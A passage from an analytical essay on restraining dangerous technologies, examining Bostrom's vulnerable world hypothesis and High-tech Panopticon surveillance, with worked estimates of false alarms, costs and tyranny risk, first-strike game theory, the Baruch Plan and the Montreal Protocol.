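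These cases show that norms can hold back valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them. Regulators get blamed for approving something that goes wrong but get little credit for approving something that goes well, so they lean towards refusal. Early restraint can also reinforce itself. For example, opponents of geoengineering experiments argue that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, but showing this would require experiments.

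A norm among a small group of scientists can also collapse quickly. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric scientist, broke the taboo on writing about geoengineering, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. A worse example in biology is the genetic engineering of humans, which AI Impacts lists among the plausible cases it hasn't investigated. Most scientists agreed that it was too early to edit embryos meant for pregnancy, but in 2018 He Jiankui announced in China that he had done it and that twins had been born. The norm didn't stop him, though it was strong enough that a court sent him to prison.

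Nobody can calculate a success rate from these lists, because their compilers looked for cases of restraint and there is no matching list of every technology that people might have wanted to restrain. Many entries are only candidates. Unlike the failures, the successes are provisional, because a technology that people have resisted so far may still arrive next year. In two of AI Impacts' three investigated cases, the technology was probably beneficial. These cases are evidence that society can reject a technology, but not that it chooses the right ones to reject.

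Slowing a technology is different from preventing it entirely. AI Impacts counts Italy's ban on nuclear power as restraint, although France built a great deal of it. With an organism that spreads by itself, containment would fail if even one country made it. Suppose that 100 laboratories could make a mirror bacterium, and that each had a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in any year. The chance that none would do it in 30 years is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. With ten laboratories, it is about 74 per cent. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a norm against making mirror bacteria should be accompanied by efforts to keep the number of capable laboratories small.

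Maas lists conditions that seem to have helped restraint in the past: a long development time with an uncertain payoff, no profitable uses along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. Mirror bacteria meet some of these conditions, since they would take a long time to develop and few people want them. But mirror-image drugs are a profitable use along the way, and no single institution controls the research. The prospects for restraint are therefore good for the next several years but much less clear after that, when drug research may have completed most of the steps needed to make the bacteria.

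### Lions and lambs

The mathematician John von Neumann would have expected this difficulty. In his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, which Clancy quotes at length, he argued that the parts of science are too intertwined to block only the objectionable technologies, and that in the long run nothing short of ending all technological progress would work. He wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". As evidence he cited military secrecy, which he thought kept classified science apart from open science for perhaps five years. He also thought that banning invention went against the whole spirit of the industrial age.

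If von Neumann was right, we could only accept every technology or give up all of them. Bostrom rejects giving them all up as unrealistic and ruinous, and Clancy's model gives some idea of how much would be lost. Setting aside the possibility that civilization ends, Clancy finds that the benefits of faster science outweigh its dangers unless those dangers cause extra deaths each year equal to more than about 0.15 per cent of the population, or 12 million people today. The forecasts he trusts most are well below that. The answer changes if faster science might end civilization. The tournament's experts put the annual risk of extinction about 140 times higher than the generalists did, and anyone who believes the experts and places a high value on the distant future has a reason to prefer slower science. Clancy leans towards the generalists' estimate.

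Von Neumann's objection is stronger against permanently separating harmful work from useful work than against delaying the harmful work. Clancy notes that keeping harmful work behind useful work for even five years could be valuable if protection arrived in the meantime. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development similarly holds that the order in which inventions arrive can matter even if all of them arrive eventually. His advice includes boosting technologies that detect outbreaks and thinking twice before speeding up DNA synthesis machines.

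DNA synthesis supports von Neumann's argument, since the same machine can make material for a vaccine or a weapon. Screening is an attempt to manage this risk while letting the technology spread, by separating dangerous orders from legitimate ones one at a time.

Ćirković would reply to von Neumann that the map of possible technologies he proposes could guide research before a danger appears, instead of leaving the police to deal with it afterwards. He builds on "exploratory engineering", the study of devices that known physics allows but nobody can yet make. He would combine methods forecasters already use (expert surveys, patent analysis and mathematical methods for ranking uncertain options) into a much larger project. He claims the map would show which technologies are relatively safe to pursue, but not that it would predict which ones people will develop.

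The obvious objection is that the space of technologies is too complicated to map, particularly where the harm would come through society, as with tools that distort public debate. Ćirković replies that experts have often been wrong to call things impossible, so the burden of proof is on the sceptic. Auguste Comte thought that nobody would ever learn what stars are made of, and von Neumann himself said in 1949 that computers had reached their limits. But this list has the same defect as the lists of restraint, since it leaves out the experts who were right to call something impossible. Ćirković admits that his examples don't show the mapping can be done.

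He is also a little unfair to Bostrom, who agrees that a blind draw is the wrong picture for this purpose. Bostrom suggests giving the balls textures that hint at their color, and tying some together with strings so that pulling one out brings others with it. He also replaces the single careful hand with a crowd of prospectors, all reaching in at once for wealth, fame and citations. The strings represent von Neumann's objection. The crowd is a problem for Ćirković because a map restrains only the people who agree to follow it.

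Mirror bacteria are the best evidence that a few dangerous technologies can be identified in advance. Scientists worked out from known chemistry and immunology that these bacteria might be catastrophic, at least a decade before anyone could create them. They could safely publish the warning because it doesn't enable anyone to make the organism.

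## Surveillance strong enough to stop an individual

Easy nukes would require neither a scarce material like plutonium nor a supplier who could refuse an order. Without such a choke point, the authorities would have to watch everyone, since anyone might use the weapon, and stop each attempt before it succeeded.

Bostrom thinks a state that fully used the technology available in 2019 could plausibly have stabilized a considerable share of Type-1 vulnerabilities. To show what very intensive surveillance might look like, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate.

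### From the sensor to the arrest

The system works in four steps:

1. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. People may take it off only in places that have adequate sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles.
2. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio. Software interprets them in real time, using the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and other cues to classify what the wearer is doing.
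3. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.
4. The officer can talk to the wearer through the tag, ask for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. Police may arrest a wearer who ignores repeated warnings.

Software would blur intimate body parts and could hide faces and names until investigators needed them. Software and human supervisors would watch the officers for signs of abuse. The authorities would not need to break encryption, because the cameras would record what people typed and what appeared on their screens. Bostrom deliberately gave the system's components Orwellian names as a reminder of the other ways a government could use them.

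### Whether there would be time to intervene

Whether such a system could stop an attack depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether anyone can distinguish them from behavior nobody wants to ban. The table gives rough answers for four weapons. "Very easy nukes" is Bostrom's name for a case where anyone could make a portable hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink.

| Weapon | Time to prepare | What there is to see | What it could pass for |
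|---|---|---|---|
| Real fission bomb | Years | Large plants with hundreds of staff | Making reactor fuel |
| Germ that takes five people a year | A year | Laboratory work | Vaccine research |
| Very easy nukes | An afternoon | One person at a sink | Household chores |
| Easy nukes | Perhaps minutes | Glass, metal and a battery | Mending a lamp |

A long preparation gives the police many chances to detect a plot. If a system had a 5 per cent chance of noticing a plot on any given day, it would miss 95 per cent of one-day plots. If each day's chance were independent, it would miss only about one in 135 million year-long plots. In practice the chances would not be independent, because conspirators who could pass for vaccine researchers one day could probably do so the next. Easy nukes do badly on all three tests. Even if the software recognized the arrangement of parts at once, an officer ten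 minutes away would arrive too late.

The plotters would also know about the cameras. Brewer (2022) points out in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* that image classifiers have been notoriously easy to fool, and that anyone planning an attack would have a strong reason to learn how. A classifier that works well on ordinary people might therefore do much worse on the few it is meant to catch.

### What it would cost

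Bostrom says that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For 8 billion people, that is $1.12 trillion a year. He does not estimate what the system would cost.

The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects world GDP for 2026 at $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates and $222.8 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. The bill is 0.89 per cent of GDP by the first measure and 0.50 per cent by the second, and it would stay below 1 per cent by either measure even with 9 billion people. In 2019, world GDP was $88.5 trillion at market rates and $140.6 trillion at purchasing power parity, so monitoring the roughly 7.7 billion people then alive would have cost 1.2 per cent or 0.8 per cent. Bostrom's claim was therefore true at the time only at purchasing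 power parity. Market rates seem more suitable for cameras and chips, which cost much the same everywhere, and purchasing power parity for the wages of the people watching.

It is harder to tell whether $140 would be enough. That is 38 cents a day to pay for the tag, the officers, and transmitting and interpreting round-the-clock video. Even poor-quality video, at one megabit per second, produces almost 11 gigabytes per person per day. Bostrom relies on the falling prices of cameras, storage and computing, and on rapid progress in software that analyzes video.

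He also argues that at $140 the system would plausibly pay for itself, because it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime and so reduce government spending on police, courts and prisons. However, governments would save this money only by using the system against ordinary crime. A government that built it solely to prevent mass destruction would therefore have a financial reason to expand its use from the first day.

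### False alarms

Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting an attack, and that the software wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 8 million innocent people. Even if it also flags every plotter, only about one flagged person in a thousand will be guilty. In general,

*innocent people flagged per plotter caught = (false-positive rate × innocent people) ÷ (detection rate × plotters)*

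Bostrom thinks that if easy nukes had already destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The table assumes that the software detects every plotter.

| False-positive rate | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter, if there are 8,000 plotters | Innocent people per plotter, if there are 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
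| 1% | 80 million | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

A system with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent would imprison ten times as many innocent people per plotter as a terrified public might accept. A rate of 0.01 per cent would meet that limit but still imprison 800,000 innocent people. If only one person in a billion is a plotter, the low end of the plausible range, the rate would have to be 0.00001 per cent to meet the same limit.

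As an alternative to universal monitoring, Bostrom mentions a policy of detaining anyone who seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. If the probabilities were accurate, people just over that threshold would include about 99 innocent people for every plotter. But he describes the indicators as unreliable, and the ratio would be worse if they exaggerated the danger.

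In the Panopticon, an officer reviews each flag first, and most wearers would never know about it, which makes false alarms much more tolerable. If the software flagged 8 million people a day and each case took ten minutes, about 170,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could review them all. That workforce is large but not impossible for the whole world. The burden on the public would be larger than the daily figure suggests, though. If each innocent person had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of triggering an alarm every day, about 31 per cent of them, or roughly 2.5 billion people, would trigger at least one a year.

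Review can also introduce mistakes. If the officers cleared 99 per cent of the innocent people, only 80,000 of them would remain, or ten per plotter. If they also wrongly cleared 1 per cent of the plotters, 80 plotters would go free. In the worst cases, only about one miss in 156,000 is tolerable, and this limit applies to the software, the officers and the police response together. Protecting the innocent by requiring stronger evidence at any of these stages would generally increase misses.

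Bostrom suggests that citizens could do some of the reviewing. The software would send an anonymized clip to 100 people chosen at random, and the authorities would receive the original only if at least ten of them thought it needed investigation. Suppose each viewer has a 5 per cent chance of finding an innocent clip suspicious. About 2.8 per cent of innocent clips would then get ten votes, so 8 million clips would require 800 million viewings and produce about 225,000 referrals. If each viewer had a 30 per cent chance of recognizing a real plot, the panel would miss fewer than one in two million. At 20 per cent, it would miss about one in 430. The panel's reliability therefore depends heavily on how well untrained people recognize an unfamiliar danger. These figures hold only if viewers make mistakes independently, but a plot that looks like vaccine research would probably fool most of the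 panel.

A government could reduce the number of alarms by making only certain people wear tags. Bostrom imagines a long list of "individuals of heightened concern", who would wear them instead of going to prison. With 8 million people on the list and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the software would flag about 8,000 innocent people, or one for each of the 8,000 plotters if they were all on the list. But if 1 per cent of the plotters were not on the list, nobody would be watching those 80 people.

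### What governments and companies can do now

Governments already use parts of such a system. Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, describe citywide face-recognition networks, software that removes social media posts in real time, and "pre-crime" dashboards that try to predict offences. They consider such AI the operating system of modern surveillance. It takes in huge amounts of data and reaches conclusions in ways outsiders can't inspect, which would make it hard for a wrongly flagged person to object.

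Democracies use AI for surveillance too. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy* (2025) cites a March 2025 Axios report that the US State Department had started a programme called "Catch and Revoke", which used AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students with visas. The programme shows that a government can examine far more posts than its staff could read unaided. But reading what people have published is much easier than recognising from their hand movements that they are building a weapon. The programme also dealt with speech, whereas the case for the Panopticon concerns acts of mass destruction.

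Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026) predicts surveillance much closer to the Panopticon, with AI systems soon able to track everything people do in public and much of what they do in private. When a system detects someone shoplifting, littering or jaywalking, it will record the offense in the person's official file and immediately alert the authorities. The essay compares this to a speed camera that could enforce any rule, and calls on the public to reject it through policy.

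Nobody has measured error rates for the Panopticon's task, which is to recognize preparations for an attack with a weapon that doesn't exist yet. Testers could count false alarms fairly easily in a trial, because almost everyone flagged would be innocent. Counting misses would be much harder, because there would be almost no real plots and testers would have to stage them. To be 95 per cent confident that the system misses fewer than one plot in 156,000, they would have to stage about 470,000 realistic plots and see it catch every one. Even then, they could not be sure that real plotters would behave like the actors.

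Bostrom thinks universal surveillance could arrive without anyone deciding to build it. People might accept more monitoring in exchange for convenient apps, and governments might add some to prevent child abuse and small-scale terrorism, until universal surveillance was only a small step away. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* supports this view by arguing that people's sense of what is reasonable changes with what technology makes possible. A dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, prompted the post. Anthropic had refused to allow domestic bulk surveillance. A company's refusal can slow the move toward universal surveillance, but only while the government can't get a similar model elsewhere.

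### Building the system early and leaving it switched off

Bostrom argues that if governments wait for a specific danger before building a Panopticon, the warning might come too late. A leading biology laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. Governments could then have days or hours to respond. Building a reliable system would take many years, and winning public support for it might take as long.

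He therefore considers building the system in advance and using little of its capacity until an emergency. A civilization that did this would be able to police preventively even if the authorities were not yet watching everyone, so it would no longer have one of the three features of the semi-anarchic default condition.

Standby surveillance has practical weaknesses. If the tags were off until an emergency, they would not record what plotters had done beforehand, so the system might miss the early months of a year-long project. Operators would have little experience of running it at full scale, and faults that appear only in normal use would stay hidden until an emergency. Regular tests would help with both problems, but frequent testing would bring the system closer to continuous surveillance.

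The more serious objection is that a government could abuse the system. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that the authorities turn on only with a warrant. They might respect the law for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and a later government could use them against the public out of panic, malice or too much faith in its own judgment. Bostrom accepts that building such a system, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", creates a risk even if nobody intends to abuse it.

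Bostrom replies that not building a surveillance system could be even riskier. If a catastrophe would eventually frighten governments into building one in a rush, a careful system built in calm times might prevent that much worse system. This is possible, but it assumes that the rushed programme is likely anyway and that the careful system's safeguards would survive the same panic. Bostrom also lists ways a well-meant project could go wrong: people could subvert it while building it, its design flaws could appear only after a period of normal operation, or it could work as intended and inspire other governments to build systems without its democratic safeguards.

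### Safeguards, and what nobody has built

Debates about surveillance usually treat privacy and security as a trade-off. Garfinkel (2018), in *The future of surveillance*, asks whether better technology could increase the benefits of surveillance without increasing its drawbacks. Brewer gives the simple example of airport scanners, which let staff search only the bags that look suspicious.

She also describes a method for analyzing encrypted phone records. Suppose the police think one person committed three robberies and want to know which phones were near all three. Ordinarily they would get three lists of everyone whose phone had used the nearby masts, and most of those people would have nothing to do with the crimes. The cryptographers Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford developed a way to compare the lists while they are still encrypted, so the police learn only the numbers that appear on all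 three.

Bostrom would apply the same principle to the whole system, and calls this "structured transparency". Each official would see only the information they legitimately needed, with names and other details removed where possible. The system would operate only with the permission of several independent parties, so that no single one could take it over. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that is both highly effective and somewhat resistant to misuse, but says the chance of achieving this in practice needs further study.

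Requiring permission makes abuse harder, but it can also block a legitimate response. Suppose five institutions must all agree before an officer can identify a suspect, and each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly refusing or failing to answer in time. They would block about 5 per cent of legitimate requests, which is far too many for the worst Type-1 cases. If approval from any three of the five were enough, they would block only about one legitimate request in 100,000. But three institutions are easier to capture than five. If a would-be dictator had a 10 per cent chance of capturing each one, the chance of capturing all five would be one in 100,000, and the chance of capturing at least three would be about 0.9 per cent. These figures assume that each institution fails or is captured independently of the others. A party that won control of the courts might well control the police inspectorate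 too, in which case requiring permission from both would add little protection.

Nielsen asks for a more ambitious system, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". It would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those people enjoy today, including many kinds of privacy and the freedom to pursue most science. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees. Some would be mathematical proofs and others practical safeguards, because no proof can cover everything that might happen in the real world.

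He is encouraged by how little harm some existing surveillance has done. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the average citizen. If someone had told him in 2000 how much data technology companies and the US National Security Agency would hold by 2023, he would have expected far more abuse. He also thinks designers have hardly explored the alternatives, because most surveillance systems have had little outside supervision, no effective competition, and few checks by people with different motives. The messaging app Signal shows what is possible when the people in charge put users first.

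The comparison with Apple is only partly reassuring. As Nielsen notes, Apple has no power of life and death over him. Its customers can also leave, and courts can punish it. A universal surveillance system would have no competitors, and Nielsen himself says that surveillance tends towards monopoly. The system he wants to design might therefore lack whatever has restrained the technology companies.

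He leaves the design to future work. Cryptographers can already keep data private in particular comparisons, like the one between phone lists. A complete system would have to keep continuous video of billions of people private, respond within minutes, and preserve its safeguards even when the government that runs it wants to remove them. Nobody has shown how to do all of this at once. Nielsen doubts that the benefits of the Panopticon as described would outweigh its harms, and suspects there are other solutions.

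### Objections to the Panopticon even if it works

Brewer starts with the best case, in which good people run the surveillance system, it works almost perfectly, the public has agreed to it democratically, and it covers the whole world. She still expects it to do harm. Following the legal scholar Neil Richards, she argues that people often develop new ideas in private before they are ready to defend them, so constant observation would push them towards conventional opinions. Surveillance might also make trust less valuable, because part of the value of trust comes from choosing whom to trust. And a society that relied on a single defence might neglect the others and be unprepared when that defence failed.

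She then drops the favorable assumptions one at a time:

- If bad people run the system, they can use it to stay in power. Attackers would also have a new target, since a job inside the surveillance agency would give them more power than most weapons.
- If the system is less effective than people believe, the public bears the costs and gets a false sense of security.
- If the public hasn't agreed to it, people are less likely to comply, and democracy has already suffered a loss.
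- If some countries stay out, an attacker can work there.

She also expects governments to extend the system to lesser crimes, since the cameras would already be in place, and these might include peaceful protest under a semi-authoritarian leader. She concludes that universal surveillance is probably a bad idea, but describes her arguments as early thoughts. The concern extends beyond Bostrom's opponents. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a personal blog post about the use of AI for spying and weapons, ranks harm to democracy among the most important risks of AI.

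Another objection is that the Panopticon might not reduce the danger it is meant to reduce. A government can't prevent catastrophes for long unless it stays in power, so it would have a reason to suppress opponents whatever its original purpose. It might also suppress harmless technologies, because rapid innovation can create new centers of wealth and influence. And it would want to be better armed than anyone who might overthrow it, which could lead it to develop the weapons it had forbidden to others. Even a government able to prevent a disaster might choose not to. Many governments subsidize fossil fuels, even though they know the damage this does and have the power to stop.

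History supports part of this, since governments have killed their own citizens on an enormous scale, whereas no individual has yet devastated a civilization. Bostrom describes how a surveillance state could conceivably cross the 15 per cent threshold by itself. Today a ruler who killed a large part of the population would usually provoke a revolt and wreck the economy, but AI police could put down the revolt and robots could keep the economy running. Bostrom adds that a ruler with such tools would generally have less reason to kill, since he could stay in power without it and could afford to give everyone a good standard of living.

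Critics also propose alternatives to surveillance, such as cheap vaccines and better protective equipment. If these would contain the damage, they are clearly preferable, but then the technology wouldn't be a Type-1 vulnerability. The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone will ever discover a technology that ordinary protection can't handle.

Some of the criticism attacks a stronger claim than the one Bostrom makes. He argues that universal surveillance would be necessary for a *general* ability to withstand technologies that give individuals the power of mass destruction. This is a reason for such surveillance, but other reasons could outweigh it. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks because he considers them well known, and he warns readers not to infer that he thinks they are weak. His argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly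 opposes, so it doesn't justify using the cameras against littering or protest. This limit is important in principle, but it describes how the system ought to be used, and cameras that could record someone building a bomb would record a protest just as clearly.

### The risk of catastrophe against the risk of tyranny

Bostrom says that the strength of his argument is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. A simple inequality shows how this probability competes with the risk of tyranny. Leaving aside the everyday costs and benefits, building the system is worthwhile if

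*p × s > t × b*

Here *p* is the probability that a vulnerability will appear that no milder measure can contain, and *s* is the share of the resulting disasters that the system would prevent. The variable *t* is how much the system increases the probability of lasting tyranny, and *b* is how bad that tyranny would be compared with the disaster.

If *p* is 10 per cent, *s* is 50 per cent, and tyranny and devastation are equally bad, the system is worth building as long as it adds less than 5 percentage points to the risk of tyranny. If *p* is only 1 per cent, the limit falls to half a percentage point. Someone might think that lasting tyranny is five times as bad as devastation, because survivors could rebuild after losing 15 per cent of the population but might never escape a government that watched everyone. With *p* at 10 per cent, the limit would then be 1 percentage point.

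Nobody knows these numbers, but three things tend to make the case for surveillance weaker than it first appears. The first is that *p* is smaller than the probability of the hypothesis, which could be true because of a safe first strike that domestic surveillance would not prevent. Bostrom thinks surveillance could make such dangers worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people.

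It is also hard to make *s* large. Under the earlier assumptions about the size of the residual, police who stopped 99 per cent of attempts would remove only about half of the Type-1 risk, and countries that stayed out of the system would reduce that share further. *t* also grows with time. If a standby system had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of coming under a tyrant's control, the chance over fifty years would be about 5 per cent. At 0.5 per cent a year, it would be about 22 per cent. The public would bear this risk from the day the system was ready, even if no black ball ever appeared.

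If a specific Type-1 technology were clearly about to arrive, *p* would be close to 100 per cent. With no other defence, even a large risk of tyranny might then be worth accepting, provided that the system could stop the attacks. Without such evidence, narrower measures offer more benefit for the risk they carry. Monitoring the staff of certain laboratories, tracking key equipment and protecting whistleblowers would each prevent only some disasters, but would give a would-be dictator very little. Bostrom himself suggests that it might be prudent to begin with partial measures like these, though he warns that their protection could be temporary.

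## Agreement between states, or one power above them

Domestic surveillance can't contain a weapon that a government wants to use itself, because the police and the people preparing the attack both work for that government. In a "safe first strike", both governments could watch all their citizens and still have the same reason to attack each other. Either the two governments have to trust each other, or someone else has to restrain them both.

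Something like a safe first strike may already have existed for a time. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who said that for a period the Americans could identify Soviet submarines individually and knew exactly where they were, although Cold War planners generally believed that an attacker could not find missile submarines. Bostrom also cites research suggesting that better sensors, data processing and drones now threaten the ability of states with small nuclear arsenals to retaliate.

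### The first strike as a game

Suppose two states, A and B, must each decide whether to wait or strike. Peace is worth 0 to each, and being destroyed is worth −100. Striking first is worth −10, because the state survives but suffers from fallout and a worldwide depression. If both decide to strike, each has an even chance of striking first, so each expects −55, the average of −10 and −100. The numbers are invented, but they follow the order of outcomes in Bostrom's example.

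| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −100, B: −10 |
| **A strikes** | A: −10, B: −100 | A: −55, B: −55 |

A does best to wait if it is sure that B will wait, and to strike if it is sure that B will strike. Suppose A thinks there is a probability *q* that B will strike. Waiting is then worth −100*q* to A, and striking is worth −10(1 − *q*) − 55*q*, so striking is better when *q* is above 10/55, or about 18 per cent. B can do the same calculation, so anything that makes A nervous also gives B a reason to strike, and A knows this. The two could go to war without either wanting to, unless their forces can survive a first strike and retaliate.

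Both states are worse off if attacking is profitable. Bostrom imagines technology that makes land or raw materials valuable enough to conquer. If a successful first strike is worth +5 instead of −10, each state does better by striking, no matter what the other does. Both therefore strike, and each has an expected payoff of −47.5, although both would have preferred peace. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than a binding agreement would.

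An enforcer changes the payoffs by imposing an expected penalty *P* on any state that tries to strike, where *P* is the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity. In the original game, the level of suspicion at which striking becomes the better choice rises to (10 + *P*)/55. A penalty of 20 raises it from 18 to 55 per cent, and with a penalty above 45, striking is never the better choice. When the attack is profitable, a penalty above 5 is enough to prevent a strike as long as each side expects the other to wait. The penalty must exceed 52.5 to make waiting the best choice even for a state that expects an attack.

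It is hard to see who would punish a state that had just destroyed its main rival. Bostrom would therefore have a global authority act much earlier, ordering every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and inspecting as intrusively as necessary to ensure that nobody rebuilt them. Inspections would also reduce *q* directly, since a government that can see its rival has no missiles has little reason to fear a strike. He suggests that the authority could instead keep an arsenal in case a state secretly rearmed, but it would then have a safe first strike against everyone else.

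### When one refusal is enough

Type-1 vulnerabilities also require agreement between states, because every state has to police its own population. If each of 195 states has an independent 99 per cent chance of complying, then

*probability that all comply = 0.99¹⁹⁵ ≈ 14 per cent*

For a 95 per cent chance that all of them comply, each would need to be about 99.97 per cent reliable.

At 99 per cent, about two states would be expected to fail. An average state has roughly 41 million people, so if one person in a million is willing to use the weapon, those two states would hold about 80 such people, with nobody watching for them. Plotters from other countries could also move there. Civilization could probably survive the loss of 80 cities, but not 80 releases of a germ that kills billions.

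States don't decide entirely independently. If a large country refuses to take part, its allies may refuse too, and if membership brings trade or protection, countries may join in groups. The number of states that matter also depends on the technology. If only ten have the industry to make the weapon, the chance that all ten comply is about 90 per cent. So a choke point that makes the weapon harder to build also makes a treaty easier to keep.

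Bostrom compares a state that refused to police a Type-1 technology, however well governed it was otherwise, to a failed state that shelters pirates. Other states would have good grounds for complaint and, if they were frightened enough, might claim a right to intervene. A country's constitutional right to privacy could then become a reason for others to coerce it.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States tried to create an enforcer for nuclear weapons in 1946, when it was the only country that had them. A group of consultants led by David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its technical expert, proposed an international authority that would own the facilities and materials needed to make bombs. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the group left out penalties to avoid suggesting that it distrusted the Soviet Union.

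President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old adviser to several presidents, to present the American proposal. Baruch kept most of the consultants' plan but insisted on punishment. His speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, set out the main terms:

- *Ownership.* An International Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that produced dangerous quantities of bomb material. It alone could do research on atomic explosives.
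- *Inspection.* The Authority would license and inspect less dangerous work, such as medical uses and research reactors.
- *Punishment.* Penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants would be immediate and certain. No country could use its veto in the UN Security Council to protect an offender.
- *Sequence.* The system would take effect in stages. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only when the controls were working.

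Ownership was meant to make inspection easier. Today's IAEA inspectors have to judge whether a country's enrichment plant is really for civilian use. Under Baruch's plan, any such plant that the Authority didn't run would have been illegal, so finding one would have been enough to prove a violation. But a government could seize a plant on its territory, and Baruch estimated that it could then make a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He wanted to abolish the veto for atomic offences because there would be so little time to argue. A country that can veto its own punishment faces an expected penalty of zero in the first-strike game, however severe the official punishment.

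Many delegates approved of the speech in public, but *Time*'s *International: Faces to the Sun* reported that in private they called the veto clause "unrealistic". Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite sequence. States would first ban the production, possession and use of nuclear weapons, and only then discuss how to check compliance. He also refused to give up the veto.

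Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories to outsiders and given up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. The Americans promised to eliminate their stockpile only once the Authority could ensure that nobody else could build a bomb (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. American troops were leaving Europe quickly and Soviet troops were not, so Washington regarded its bombs as protection.

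A better sequence would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, shows that he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection that November. But the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. His foreign minister had suggested the change because the Americans were criticizing the Soviet position for omitting controls. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

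The Americans didn't compromise on the main terms either. On 31 December the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and by early 1947 it had effectively failed.

The American monopoly also gave the Soviet Union a reason to wait. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two leaders of American wartime science, had predicted that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. They were right. A government that expects to have its own bomb within a few years has little to gain from a treaty that forbids building one.

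### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful agreement to restrict a dangerous technology covered chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. Manufacturers used them as refrigerants and in spray cans because they seemed much safer than the flammable or poisonous alternatives. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. An earlier estimate had suggested that losing 1 per cent of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year.

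In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Cass Sunstein (2007) explains how this warning led to a treaty. Americans used almost half of the world's CFCs, and they soon cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half. The government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. European governments resisted similar rules, partly under pressure from their chemical companies, and negotiations made no progress for several years. In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1957. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, supported international limits. American companies were making progress on substitutes and expected to do well in the new market. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

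Sunstein's main argument is that the treaty did not have to solve a prisoner's dilemma, because the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had. The Reagan administration's economists found that the benefits to Americans of restricting CFCs would far exceed the costs. Government studies estimated that ozone loss would otherwise cause more than five million additional deaths from skin cancer by 2165. Many countries reduced their emissions earlier and further than the treaty required.

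Other countries had less to gain, and the treaty gave them a further reason to join. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members starting in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them starting in 1993. Later provisions covered products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Members also promised not to subsidize the export of equipment for making CFCs. Non-members could still trade in these goods with members if they followed the treaty's rules and reported their data.

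A country gains from joining such a treaty if

*its own benefit from its cuts + the trade it would lose by staying out > the cost of its cuts*

Suppose the cuts would cost a country 10 and bring it benefits worth 4. It would refuse to join for the sake of the ozone layer alone, but it would join if staying out also cost it 7 in lost trade. The threat of lost trade gets stronger as more countries join, because those outside have fewer partners left. It also addressed DuPont's worry that production would move to countries that hadn't signed. The members enforced the treaty by controlling their own borders, so they needed no world authority.

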